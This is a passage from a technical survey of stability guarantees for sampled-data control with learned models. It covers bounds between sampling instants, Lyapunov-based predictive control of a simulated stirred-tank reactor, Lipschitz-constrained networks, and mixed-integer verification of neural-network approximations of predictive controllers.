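Sometimes the designer can establish this without a sampled model. *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (Vallarella and Haimovich, 2022) compares a controller with the continuous-time law it approaches as h goes to zero. If the dynamics and both laws are Lipschitz, and the difference between the laws is proportional to ‖x‖ and shrinks with h, the sampled loop is exponentially stable near the target for small h exactly when the continuous-time loop is. Checking the continuous-time loop only requires the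 eigenvalues of its linear approximation. The result doesn't cover the triple-integrator controller, because its gains grow without bound as h shrinks and approach no continuous-time law.

### Between the sampling instants

V can rise between samples even if it decreases from one sample to the next. On the one-dimensional plant with h = 0.6, the state reaches zero after 0.41 seconds, but the controller holds its input until the end of the period, when the state is −0.64 times its starting value. V falls by 36 per cent over the whole period but rises during the last third. In the double-integrator example, the position is zero at every sample, but the plant swings out to h/4 and back during each hold.

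If the plant's speed is at most C, the plant is always within Ch/2 of a sampled state, because every moment is within h/2 seconds of a sampling instant. So when all the samples lie in the level set V ≤ c, V never exceeds c + L_V Ch/2. For example, a plant that moves at no more than 2 units per second and is sampled every 0.1 seconds can stray at most 0.1 units outside the certified set, which may still be too far if there is a wall at the set's edge.

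Vallarella and colleagues remove the extra term for controllers whose inputs do not depend on h. Their guarantee holds for every sequence of sampling periods below the limit. The state partway through a hold is the state a sensor would have measured if the next sample had come at that moment, so the bound for sampled states also covers that state.

In their 2022 paper, Taylor and colleagues deliberately guarantee safety only at the sampling instants. Methods that guarantee it throughout the sampling period h usually add a margin containing an exponential of Lipschitz constants and h, and they need exceptionally fast sampling to perform well. Taylor and colleagues argue that when sampling is fast, violations between samples may be too small to matter or even to detect. This argument is reasonable for a soft limit on an angle, but harder to defend when a violation means a collision.

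### Formulas for a safe period

The theorems above guarantee that a small enough h exists, and some of their proofs also give a bound on it. The proof by Nešić and colleagues requires ρ(h) to be small enough for V to keep half of its modelled decrease, and hρ(h) to be small compared with the remainder, so that one step cannot carry the plant far outside it. For the one-dimensional plant and a remainder of 0.05, these conditions require h below about 0.012, although the real loop converges to zero for any h below 0.69.

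The worked example of Vallarella and colleagues is more extreme. For the plant dx/dt = x³ + u with |x| ≤ M, they prove that V falls fast enough on the Euler model if

h < 1/(670(1 + M² + M⁴ + … + M¹⁶)).

For M = 1 this is 0.00017 seconds. Direct calculation shows that, without measurement errors, the same decrease condition still holds at h = 0.6, which is more than 3,000 times as long. The paper's simulation starts from x = 5, where the formula requires a period of about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The derivation discards terms that help V decrease and replaces the others with their absolute values, so each power of x makes the formula more conservative.

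Emulation offers a less conservative calculation, which treats the out-of-date input as a disturbance. *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) takes this approach with a controller designed from measurements. It shows that the system remains stable as long as the norm of the difference between the last sampled state and the current state stays below a small enough fraction of the current state's norm.

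For the one-dimensional plant, x changes at the rate −2x − 3e, where e = x₀ − x and x₀ is the last sample, so |x| is certain to fall while |e| is below two thirds of |x|. The plant reaches this threshold 0.18 seconds after any sample, so 0.18 seconds is a safe sampling period, about a quarter of the true limit. An event-triggered controller would monitor the error continuously and update the input only when the error reaches the threshold. On this plant it would update every 0.18 seconds, but on a nonlinear plant the intervals would vary with the state.

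General formulas of this type also exist. *A characterization of integral input-to-state stability for hybrid systems* (2016) shows that an explicit maximum sampling period from earlier work on emulated controllers also preserves a form of robustness to disturbances. The conditions in *Global Stability Results for Systems Under Sampled-Data Control* determine the maximum period directly, without a formula for the plant's motion, and still hold when the sampling schedule changes. For neural-network controllers with irregular sampling, *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) adds terms to V that depend on the time since the last sample and the time until the next.

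### Irregular measurements and a learned predictor

Irregular sampling causes a different problem when a neural network has to predict the state. *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* covers plants whose inputs take effect only after a delay, as in the remote control of a robot. The controller must act on the state the plant will be in when the input takes effect. Computing that state means solving a differential equation online. To speed this up, the paper trains a neural operator, which is a network that maps one function to another.

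One design has the network predict the whole trajectory until the next measurement. If its worst error is ε, the remainder in the stability guarantee depends on ε alone, but the measurements must arrive at equal intervals. In the other design, the network predicts only the state at the end of the delay, and the controller integrates the plant's equations from there until a new measurement arrives. The intervals may then vary up to a maximum h, but the error that enters the guarantee becomes

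ε · exp(C_f (1 + C_κ) h),

where C_f and C_κ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant's rate of change and of the control law. In both designs the plant is semiglobally practically stable. A larger error increases the remainder and also reduces the set of starting states that the proof covers.

The exponential bounds how far two predicted trajectories can separate in the worst case. For the one-dimensional plant, C_f = 1 and C_κ = 3, so the factor is 1.5 at h = 0.1 and 7.4 at h = 0.5. But the predicted motion follows dx/dt = −2x, so an initial error shrinks to 82 per cent of its size after 0.1 seconds and 37 per cent after 0.5. The bound is loose because it adds the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the controller without allowing for feedback, as the composed constant did for the grid.

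In simulation, both designs tracked a moving reference with a six-joint robot arm, under a 0.2-second delay and noisy measurements. The intervals were 0.05 seconds in the regular case and 0.02 to 0.1 seconds in the irregular case. The networks took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 25 milliseconds for a numerical solver. Their validation error was 10⁻⁴, and the paper suggests using test error as an estimate of ε. But the theorem requires the largest error over all states and input histories that can occur, and an average over test trajectories can be far below that.

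## A chemical reactor under predictive control: model error and sampling period in one inequality

Chemical plants have used model predictive control (MPC) since the 1980s. At every sampling instant, an optimiser searches for a short sequence of inputs that minimises a cost, using a model to predict how the plant will respond. The controller applies the first input, holds it for one sampling period, measures the state and plans again. *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods* (Wu, Christofides and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure does not always stabilise the plant.

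Lyapunov-based MPC adds a decrease condition to the optimisation, based on a backup controller that makes V decrease in the model. Far from the target, the optimiser may choose only inputs that make V decrease in the model at least as fast as the backup controller would. Close to the target, it must keep the predicted V below a small fixed level. The backup controller's inputs always meet these constraints, so a valid plan always exists. The length of the plan affects the cost but not the stability proof.

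*Machine learning‐based predictive control of nonlinear processes. Part I* (Wu, Tran and colleagues, 2019) used an ensemble of recurrent neural networks as the model. These networks predict a sequence one time step at a time and carry information from each step to the next. Wu and Christofides (2019) applied the idea to controllers that optimise a plant's economic performance. *Statistical Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (Wu, Rincon and colleagues, 2021) then combined the stability conditions with a statistical bound on the network's error.

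### The combined inequality

The proof assumes four positive constants, ĉ₁ to ĉ₄. V lies between ĉ₁‖x‖² and ĉ₂‖x‖², and its slope is at most ĉ₄‖x‖. Under the backup controller, V falls on the model at a rate of at least ĉ₃‖x‖². The proof also assumes that the model's rate of change is wrong by at most γ‖x‖, a bound that shrinks as the state approaches the target. On the plant, V then falls at a rate of at least c̃₃‖x‖², where c̃₃ = ĉ₃ − ĉ₄γ. This constant is positive if γ is below ĉ₃/ĉ₄.

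That decrease applies only at the instant of sampling, when the input is up to date. To cover the rest of the sampling period, Wu, Rincon and colleagues require

−(c̃₃/ĉ₂) ρ_s + L′_x M_F Δ ≤ −ε_w

for some positive ε_w. Here Δ is the sampling period, which the other sections call h.

The first term is the rate of decrease guaranteed at the edge of an inner level set, V ≤ ρ_s. Outside that set, ‖x‖² is at least ρ_s/ĉ₂, so V falls at a rate of at least c̃₃ρ_s/ĉ₂ at each sampling instant. Model error affects this term through c̃₃, which shrinks as γ grows.

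The second term accounts for holding the input constant between samples. M_F is the plant's highest speed, so the state moves at most M_F Δ during the hold. L′_x bounds how much V's rate of change can vary per unit of that movement with the input fixed.

The 2019 proof also allowed for disturbances. If a disturbance never exceeds w_m, and each unit of it shifts the rate of change of V by at most L′_w, the left-hand side of the inequality gains a third term, L′_w w_m.

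If the inequality holds, V falls at a rate of at least ε_w throughout the sampling period, so the behaviour between samples needs no separate bound. *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control, Operational Safety and Cybersecurity* (Wu, 2020) also uses this rate during operation, where one of the triggers for retraining the network online is based on comparing V with a line of slope −ε_w.

The inequality has no grid term because the proof assumes that the conditions on V hold at every state. But the sampling term is a constant, and any constant margin limits the proof to practical stability.

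The one-dimensional plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −3x shows how large that term can be. Take V = x² on |x| ≤ 1, inputs of magnitude up to 3, and γ = 0.2. Suppose V falls at a rate of 4x² on the model. Then ĉ₂ = 1, ĉ₄ = 2 and c̃₃ = 3.6, while the plant has M_F = 4 and L′_x = 10. The inequality becomes 3.6ρ_s > 40Δ. At Δ = 0.1 it requires ρ_s above 1.1, which is outside the region, so it proves nothing. At Δ = 0.01 it proves that V falls for |x| above 0.33, and at Δ = 0.001 for |x| above 0.11. Making the sampling period ten times shorter reduces this threshold only by a factor of about three, because the decrease in V is proportional to x². The real loop converges to zero at any sampling period below 0.69.

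### How far a prediction drifts in one period

The controller also needs to know how far the real state can be from the predicted one at the end of a period. Let x be the real state and x̂ the predicted state, both starting from the same measurement and receiving the same input. Their difference grows for two reasons. The model's rate of change is wrong by up to E_M, and once the states have separated, the plant's own dynamics can push them further apart at a rate of up to L_x times the distance between them. The distance e therefore satisfies

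de/dt ≤ L_x e + E_M, with e(0) = 0.

Solving this gives the published bound,

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ (E_M/L_x)(e^(L_x t) − 1).

This bound is close to E_M t for short times and grows exponentially for longer ones. If L_x is 50 per hour, the bound is 0.013E_M after 0.01 hours and 2.9E_M after 0.1 hours, so predicting ten times as far ahead makes it about 230 times as large.

The stability proof needs the bound for only one period, since the controller measures the state again at the next sample. To plan further ahead, a network that predicts one period at a time must use its own output as the next starting state, so its errors accumulate over the horizon. This makes the plan less accurate, but the decrease constraint depends only on the measured state.

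### Four nested level sets

The proof uses four level sets, one inside another.

| Level set | Role |
|---|---|
| V ≤ ρ̂ | The region of starting states that the proof covers |
| V ≤ ρ_min | Where the real state ends up |
| V ≤ ρ_nn | Where the optimiser must keep the predicted state once the plant has entered |
| V ≤ ρ_s | Where V may rise during a hold |

When V is between ρ_s and ρ̂, the combined inequality ensures that V falls. Inside the set where V is at most ρ_s, the available decrease is too small to offset the effect of holding the input constant for a sampling period, so the proof does not require V to fall. The state can therefore leave this set, and ρ_nn is the highest value V can reach on the model one sampling period after starting there, under any permitted input.

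The real state can be slightly further out than the predicted one. Writing f_w for the drift bound after one period, the paper requires

ρ_min ≥ ρ_nn + ĉ₄√(ρ̂/ĉ₁) f_w + κf_w².

The second term is the largest slope of V in the region multiplied by the drift. The third, with a constant κ, accounts for the curvature of V. A plant that starts in V ≤ ρ̂ stays there and eventually remains in V ≤ ρ_min.

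### The simulated reactor

Wu, Rincon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stirred tank in which a substance A turns into B and releases heat. The state consists of the concentration of A and the temperature. The controller sets the concentration of A in the feed and the rate of heating or cooling. Its target, 1.95 kmol/m³ at 402 K, is an unstable operating point. With x₁ and x₂ as the deviations in concentration and temperature, the Lyapunov function is

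V = 1060x₁² + 44x₁x₂ + 0.52x₂².

The outer level is 368, which includes states up to 76 K from the target, and ρ_min is 2. The sampling period is 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds.

Simulations of the reactor's equations produced 200,000 short trajectories, 140,000 of them for training. The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Its training and test errors were already close to zero with 3,000 training samples.

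For each network, the researchers simulated the controlled reactor from 48 starting states for 20 sampling periods. They counted a run as stable if it stayed in the outer level set, reached V ≤ 2 and remained there, so a run that converged too slowly counted as unstable. With plenty of training data, about 78 per cent of runs were stable. This share levelled off as data increased, so the amount of data no longer limited it. With only 50 training samples, one run left the region when the temperature rose sharply after two minutes.

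Lower prediction error did not always mean better control. Networks that predicted 0.001 hours ahead had the lowest test errors, but the controller had to run them ten times in a row to cover one sampling period. Networks that predicted at least 0.006 hours ahead had higher test errors but stabilised about 90 per cent of runs, the best result in the paper.

### Whether the inequality holds for this reactor

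The paper proves stability for constants that satisfy the inequality, but gives no values for c̃₃, L′_x or M_F. The published V, levels and sampling period are enough to show that no constants satisfy the inequality for this example.

Consider the state 76 K from the target. V falls there at a rate of at least 76²c̃₃. At the target itself the rate of V is zero for any input. L′_x has to cover the change between these two states, which are 76 apart, so it is at least 76c̃₃. With this value, c̃₃ cancels from the inequality and leaves

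M_F Δ < ρ_s/(76ĉ₂).

Here ĉ₂ is about 1,060 and ρ_s is below 2, so the state could move by at most 0.000025 K per sampling period. In many of the successful runs, the state must have moved at more than 100 K per hour to reach the inner set in time. At that speed, the sampling period would have to be shorter than a millisecond.

Part of this gap comes from adding kelvins to kmol/m³ in a single distance. In coordinates where V is the squared distance from the target, the same argument allows a sampling period of at most about 6 seconds. That is still well below the 36 seconds used in the simulation, and below the 10 seconds the optimiser needs on average to compute each input. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee stability at 36 seconds, though the reactor may well be stable there.

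The formula for ρ_min is also very strict. Its slope term is about 160,000 for this V, so the drift over one period would have to stay below about 0.000012. The formula uses the slope at the edge of the whole region, but the states in question have V ≤ 2, where the slope is at most 92. Using that slope would allow a drift of about 0.02.

### From an average error to a worst-case error

The 2019 proof assumed that the model error was bounded. Wu, Rincon and colleagues tried to derive the bound from the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's expected squared error is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. This term grows with the size of the network's weights and the length of the sequence it predicts.

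This limits only the average error, but the decrease condition needs a worst-case bound. The paper moves from one to the other without showing that large errors can't occur in small areas.

Even as a bound on the average, the result is loose. The paper divides the prediction error by the network's time step of 0.0001 hours to get an error in the rate of change. With 140,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound's statistical confidence term alone is more than 100 per hour. The proof needs the total to be below γ‖x‖, which is small near the target. The paper acknowledges that meeting this condition would take ever more data as the state approaches the target, so it drops the requirement inside V ≤ ρ_s.

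The probability is also hard to interpret. In the statistical theorem, 1 − δ refers to the random choice of training data. The stability theorem applies it to each sampling period separately, and the paper describes the probability for a whole trajectory as difficult to compute. If each period failed independently with a probability of 5 per cent, only 36 per cent of 20-period runs would have no failures. According to the paper, the real probability per period is probably higher than 1 − δ, because a single large error need not push the state out of the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee does not weaken in this way over longer runs.

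### Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant

A large network can fit the noise in real plant data along with the dynamics, and its predictions then change sharply between neighbouring states. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, prevent this by designing the network to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. They scale each hidden layer's weight matrix so that it cannot lengthen any vector, and use an activation function that sorts pairs of values. Each hidden layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is at most the norm of the last weight matrix. These networks can still approximate any Lipschitz function if the last layer can amplify its input enough.

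They used the same reactor with a sampling period of 0.001 hours (3.6 seconds) and 20,000 simulated examples, each pairing a state and input with the next state. Their decrease constraint compares predicted values of V at the end of the sampling period, whereas the earlier constraint compared rates of change of V at the start. The same change was decisive in the pendulum simulation by Taylor and colleagues.

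Without noise in the training data, a constrained network with two layers of 40 neurons reached a mean squared error of 0.000028 on normalised data. The controlled reactor followed almost the same path as when the controller used the exact equations. Tan and Wu then added random noise to the training data and compared larger networks with and without the constraint.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Noise (standard deviation) | Test error, constrained | Test error, unconstrained | Lipschitz constant, constrained | Lipschitz constant, unconstrained |
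|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.1 | 0.000036 | 0.0046 | 1.12 | 245 |
| 1,280 | 0.1 | 0.000039 | 0.0069 | 1.12 | 268 |
| 640 | 0.2 | 0.000021 | 0.017 | 1.11 | 251 |
| 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.000014 | 0.031 | 1.11 | 929 |

With noise of 0.1, the constraint reduced the test error by factors of about 130 and 180. With noise of 0.2, the errors in the table imply factors of about 810 and 2,200, but Tan and Wu report 81 and 222, about a tenth as large. The unconstrained networks' errors are close to the variance of the noise (0.01 or 0.04), which suggests that the networks had learned the noise.

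If the training states cover the outer level set evenly, the error of 0.0046 in the first row corresponds to about 0.06 kmol/m³ and 2.6 K. With the reactor exactly at the target, an error of that size would give a predicted V of about 7 on average, compared with 0.06 for the constrained network. The optimiser is supposed to keep the predicted V below 2, so with the first network it would react to errors larger than the inner level set. In the simulation with these two networks, the constrained one brought the reactor to the target, while with the other V stayed much higher and kept oscillating.

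A constant near 1 suits this reactor because the state changes little in 3.6 seconds. With a longer sampling period or a faster plant, the true constant could be larger. Tan and Wu acknowledge that if the limit on the network is then too low, no amount of data will remove the model error.

A smaller Lipschitz constant for the model would also greatly reduce the number of samples needed in the sampling argument of Zhou and colleagues. Their bound on the error between samples is proportional to the sum of the plant's and the model's Lipschitz constants. If the plant's constant is also about 1.1, reducing the model's from 245 to 1.12 allows samples to be 110 times further apart. A grid over two states and two inputs would then need about 150 million times fewer samples. Tan and Wu do not make this calculation, and the bound would still require a known Lipschitz constant for the plant.

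Their own error bound is statistical, like the one from 2021. For two layers of 640 neurons and 10,500 training samples, its term for the network's complexity is in the hundreds before it is multiplied by the size of the inputs and the slope of the loss function, while the measured error is 0.000036. The formula correctly predicts that the constraint keeps the bound from growing with the weights, but the bound is far too large to use as E_M.

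Other work on stirred-tank reactors uses different models. *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling* (2024) combines a Lipschitz limit with a network whose output is a convex function of its input, which made the optimisation notably faster than with standard recurrent networks. *Stable predictive control of continuous stirred-tank reactors using deep learning* learns the reactor's continuous-time equations from sampled data and derives conditions under which a Lyapunov function for the learned equations also applies to the real system under a zero-order hold.

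### Neural Lyapunov MPC

Wu, Rincon and colleagues use a fixed quadratic V and learn only the model, as do Tan and Wu. Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, learn both V and the model. Their training data come from an existing controller that is safe but not optimal. They train a neural network V to decrease along the recorded transitions, and the MPC uses this V as the cost of the final state in its plan. A large enough weight on that cost steers the optimiser towards plans that end at a low V, so a single-step plan can be enough.

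Their theorem gives an explicit limit on the model error. Suppose that V falls to at most a fraction λ of its value at every step in the level set V ≤ l_s. For a plan of N steps, the error μ in the predicted next state has to satisfy

μ² < (1 − λ) l_s / (L_V L_f^(2N)),

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the next state with respect to the present one. The numerator is the decrease available at the edge of the level set, as in the reactor inequality. The denominator allows for an error that grows by a factor of L_f at each step of the plan. If the error is below the limit, the theorem gives practical stability from a possibly smaller set of starting states.

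The tolerable error shrinks sharply as the plan gets longer. With λ = 0.9, l_s = L_V = 1 and L_f = 2, it is 0.16 for a one-step plan and 0.0003 for a ten-step plan. Mittal and colleagues therefore use a one-step plan in their experiments.

Used as a numerical design rule, the formula can allow too large an error. For the one-dimensional plant at h = 0.1, the policy u = −3x multiplies the state by 0.79, so λ is 0.62 for V = x². With L_V = 2, the formula allows errors of up to 0.39. But a controller that achieved only this contraction could leave |x| ≤ 1 with any constant error above 0.21. A change of μ in a next state of size a changes V by up to 2aμ + μ², and the formula has no term corresponding to 2aμ. The result therefore depends on the optimiser reducing V by more than the assumed fraction. Mittal and colleagues describe their stability bounds as possibly conservative and hard to compute.

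They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum with limited torque and on a car that cannot move sideways, learning each model from 10,000 random transitions. On the pendulum, the one-step controller stabilised 35.3 per cent of starting states. The existing controller, which planned four steps ahead with the exact model, stabilised 36.0 per cent, the most the torque limit allows. On the car, the learned controller reached the target in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 81 per cent for the existing one. Standard reinforcement-learning methods succeeded in 6 to 15 per cent.

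The theorem's guarantee does not cover these results, because it assumes a formally verified V. To save time, the researchers checked V on a validation set instead. For the car with the learned model, about 8 per cent of the points failed the check even in the best training round. The researchers recommend formal verification for real applications.

### Hardware and published constants

The experiments with Lyapunov-based MPC on the reactor, and those of Mittal and colleagues, were all simulations. MPC with learned models has also run on real equipment, and the 2024 review lists a paper machine, an electrochemical reactor, a yeast bioreactor and a continuous pharmaceutical process. The review concludes that routine industrial use is still far off, partly because it is hard to get enough reliable plant data. The successful runs show that the controllers can work in practice, but they do not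 establish the constants that a stability proof needs.

The more recent *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does report some of its constants. Its main subject is a network that replaces the optimiser, and it simulates a reactor with four concentrations and a sampling period of half a minute. The next state has a Lipschitz constant of 1.11 with respect to the present state and 0.05 with respect to the input, and the disturbance is at most 0.001 mol/L per step. These numbers give a bound on the prediction error of 0.017 mol/L after ten steps and 0.58 mol/L after forty, which is most of the 0.75 mol/L feed concentration of one of the reactants. The two Lipschitz constants are numerical estimates, so the true values could be higher and the error larger.

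## Networks that imitate a predictive controller: bounded and proportional errors

A predictive controller solves an optimisation problem in every sampling period, which is usually too slow for a power converter that needs a new input every 0.1 milliseconds. Engineers can instead solve the problem offline at thousands of states and train a network to reproduce the answers, so the hardware does only a fixed amount of arithmetic per step. Here the designer trusts the plant model, and the original controller already has a stability proof. The error lies in the policy, because the network never copies the controller exactly.

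### How an input error uses up the decrease

Write e(x) for the network's input minus the predictive controller's input at state x. For a linear plant whose next state is Ax + Bu, the network produces the next state

x⁺ = Ax + B u_MPC(x) + B e(x),

where u_MPC is the original controller. Without the last term, the existing proof guarantees that V falls. The term Be(x) moves the next state and can raise V by at most L_V‖B‖‖e(x)‖. If ē is the largest error at any state, ‖B‖ē therefore plays the role of the model error ε in the general inequality. For a nonlinear plant, the Lipschitz constant of the next state with respect to the input replaces ‖B‖.

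Suppose a network copies the policy u = −3x on the one-dimensional plant. At h = 0.1 the exact sampled model is x⁺ = 1.105x + 0.105u, so

|x⁺| ≤ 0.79|x| + 0.105ē.

The policy reduces |x| by 0.21|x| per step and the network's error can add up to 0.105ē, so the state converges to the interval |x| ≤ ē/2. Shortening the sampling period doesn't change this radius. An input error changes the plant's rate of change, so its effect per step shrinks in proportion to the policy's correction. With ē = 0.1, the state converges to within 0.05 of the target. With ē = 2, the interval fills the whole region |x| ≤ 1, so the bound is no longer useful.

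### A limit on the worst error and a limit on its slope

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, turn this argument into a test for linear plants with limits on state and input. Their V is the predictive controller's own optimal cost. Suppose the original controller leaves at most a fraction q of V after each step, and let c be the highest level whose level set respects the state limits. The worst error must then stay below

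ζ = (ρ − q)c / (s L_V),

where s converts an input error into a next-state error and ρ is a number between q and 1 that the designer chooses. If ē is below ζ, a plant that starts with V ≤ c never leaves that set, and V shrinks to at most a fraction ρ of its value per step until the plant reaches a smaller level set. A larger ρ tolerates a larger error but guarantees slower convergence.

The proof also gives the size of the smaller set, which is V ≤ cē/ζ. If the worst error ē is one tenth of ζ, V is guaranteed to fall only to a tenth of c. If V is also quadratic, the plant may still be almost a third as far from the target as the edge of the outer set. In the one-dimensional example with V = |x|, ζ approaches 2 as ρ approaches 1, which matches the direct calculation.

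However small ē is, this guarantees only practical stability. The plant may not converge to the target even if the error is zero there. For example, suppose the network's error on the one-dimensional plant is 10x for |x| up to 0.001 and stays at ±0.01 beyond that. The worst error is 200 times smaller than ζ, but near the target each step multiplies the state by 0.79 + 0.105 × 10 = 1.84, so the state moves away and settles at 0.005 or −0.005.

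The cause is the slope of the error. If e(0) = 0 and the error has a Lipschitz constant ℓ near the target, then |e(x)| ≤ ℓ|x|, and

|x⁺| ≤ (0.79 + 0.105ℓ)|x|.

The state shrinks at every step if ℓ is below 2. This is a proportional error bound, and it leaves no remainder.

Fabiani and Goulart derive the general version for the region around the target where no limit on state or input is active. There the predictive controller is a linear law, and without the network's error the state after k steps is at most ςλᵏ times its initial size, for some λ below 1. The constant ς allows for temporary growth before the state shrinks. Convergence is exponential if the Lipschitz constant of the error in that region is below

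ϑ = −λ ln λ / (s′ς),

where s′ is a conversion factor like s. For the one-dimensional plant this gives 1.77, slightly stricter than the exact limit of 2.

By their main theorem, the plant converges exponentially to the target from every state with V ≤ c if ē is below ζ, the Lipschitz constant is below ϑ, and the smaller level set lies inside the region where the linear law applies. The proof assumes that the network outputs exactly the right control input at the target, since otherwise the target is not an equilibrium. Subtracting the network's error at the target from all its outputs ensures this, and at most doubles ē.

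### Computing both quantities exactly

Sampling would give only a lower bound on ē, because the error could be larger between samples. For networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, z) for an input z, an optimiser can find the exact maximum. The method describes each neuron by linear inequalities and one binary variable β. If z always lies between −2 and 3, for example, the output y satisfies

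y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + 2(1 − β), y ≤ 3β.

With β = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with β = 0 they force y = 0.

The predictive controller has a similar description when the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. At the optimum, each constraint either is active, with the solution exactly at its limit, or has no influence on the solution. One binary variable per constraint records which case holds. Maximising the difference between the two inputs over all permitted states is then a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers handle by splitting it into cases and discarding those that cannot contain the maximum. The result covers every permitted state, so the test needs no grid and no margin for the gaps between grid points. The solver also returns the state with the largest error, which the designer can add to the training data.

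A second program of the same type finds the Lipschitz constant of the error. Fixing the binary variables makes both the network and the controller affine functions of the state, so the error has a constant slope. The program maximises the size of that slope over all feasible values of the binary variables.

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) found that the time needed to solve these programs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. A longer planning horizon also slowed the solver because it adds constraints. The number of state variables does not directly affect solution time in this way, which is an advantage over grids.

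### What the tests found

Fabiani and Goulart tested six simulated systems of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. They trained small networks of 41 to 73 neurons, each on 20,000 samples. Computing the predictive controller's exact formula was practical only for the two smallest systems, where it had 2,235 and 9,161 pieces. They stopped the calculation for the other four after an hour.

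| Case | Worst error ē | Limit ζ | Lipschitz constant of the error | Limit ϑ | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 seconds |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 4 minutes |
| c | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 24 minutes |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 14 minutes |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 19 minutes |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 58 minutes |

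All six networks meet the limit on the worst error, but networks c and f exceed the limit on the slope by factors of about 11 and 8. Even so, in simulations from 1,000 starting states, their average running cost differed from the predictive controller's by only about 0.001 per cent, a smaller difference than for network e, which met both limits. But the simulations ended once the state was within 0.001 of the target, so they could not have revealed a failure to converge any closer than that.

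The limits in the table guarantee only a slow decrease in V, because Fabiani and Goulart calculated ζ with ρ = 0.9999. The guaranteed fall is 0.01 per cent per step, so halving V could take about 6,900 steps. ζ also depends on numerical estimates of c and L_V, whereas ē is exact.

Schwan and colleagues applied the same test to a double integrator, training networks of many sizes on 1,000 samples each. With c = 180, the limit ζ on the worst error was 0.1673. Sufficiently large networks stayed below it, which establishes practical stability. For exponential convergence, the plant must also reach the region where the linear law applies, and the largest level set inside that region is V ≤ 1.1. Because the final level of V is proportional to the worst error, the limit drops to 0.1673 × 1.1/180, or about 0.0010, and no network met it.

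The slope condition was even harder to meet. Its limit ϑ was 0.0436, and the Lipschitz constant of the error was generally orders of magnitude larger, even for networks whose worst error was below 0.1673. Training fits the network to the controller's values but not to its slopes. An error that rises from −0.001 to 0.001 over a distance of 0.01 barely affects the training loss, but its slope of 0.2 is more than four times the limit. Schwan and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for networks with more parameters than they need.

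### Switching controllers or checking V directly

A controller can avoid the slope condition by not using the network near the target. Schwan and colleagues start from a predictive controller designed to tolerate input errors up to a chosen size. If the network's worst error is smaller than this size, the plant converges to a known set around the target. Inside the set, a linear law replaces the network, as in the proof by Zhou and colleagues, so the combined controller is asymptotically stable.

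They tested the network part of this design on a model of a power converter, with a controller that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples, had a worst error of 0.073, which is within that tolerance.

Their other method tests the decrease condition directly. It subtracts V at the current state from V at the next state the network produces, and searches all states for the largest result. An error that pushes the plant toward the target therefore does not count against the network, whereas the ζ test assumes that every error pushes in the worst direction at the steepest point of V. The resulting optimisation problem has a nonconvex quadratic objective, which makes it harder in principle, but for larger networks the solver finished sooner than when computing the worst error.

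On the double integrator, the direct test proved asymptotic stability for networks so small that they failed to meet even the limit ζ. A few networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons failed the direct test, and Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in training. A different learned controller for the power converter also passed the direct test, with a worst error of 0.24 on an input that ranges from 0 to 1.

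That controller has run on a real converter, with a cheap microcontroller computing each input in at most 27.5 microseconds, within the 100-microsecond sampling period. The converter settled 2.33 milliseconds after starting. The experiment supports the design but does not show that the stability proof covers the hardware, because the proof applies to a linearised model of the converter.

### Nonlinear plants

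For a nonlinear plant, the predictive controller is generally not piecewise affine, and the exact programs above no longer apply. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* bounds the error from samples instead, with the same argument that Zhou and colleagues use for a plant model. If every state is within δ of a training sample, the network's error is at most

(L_MPC + L_NN)δ + ε_D,

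where L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network, and ε_D is the worst error on the training samples. The samples come from an optimiser rather than from measurements on a plant, so collecting millions of them is feasible.

For the reactor with four concentrations, the designers built a predictive controller that tolerates input errors of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. With L_MPC = 3.15, L_NN = 3.5 and an allowance of 0.01 for ε_D, the distance δ had to be 0.006, which required 6,417,883 training samples. The optimiser needed 20.7 milliseconds on average in closed loop. At that speed, generating the samples would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. Training then took 50 passes through the data.

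The theorem establishes input-to-state stability, meaning the plant ends up within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the errors and disturbances. This is a form of practical stability, the strongest result that can be proved from a constant error bound. The largest error in 100 simulated runs was 0.00086, almost 60 times smaller than the permitted 0.05, so the plant probably ends up much closer to the target than the theorem guarantees.

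The certificate also has two weak points. L_MPC is estimated as the largest slope found at 10,000 states, so the true constant could be higher. The argument requires the nearest sample to lie in the same smooth piece of the controller as the state, and the paper acknowledges that dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The guarantee holds with probability one, rather than with certainty, because it relies on random disturbances to keep the plant away from the boundaries where the controller is not smooth.

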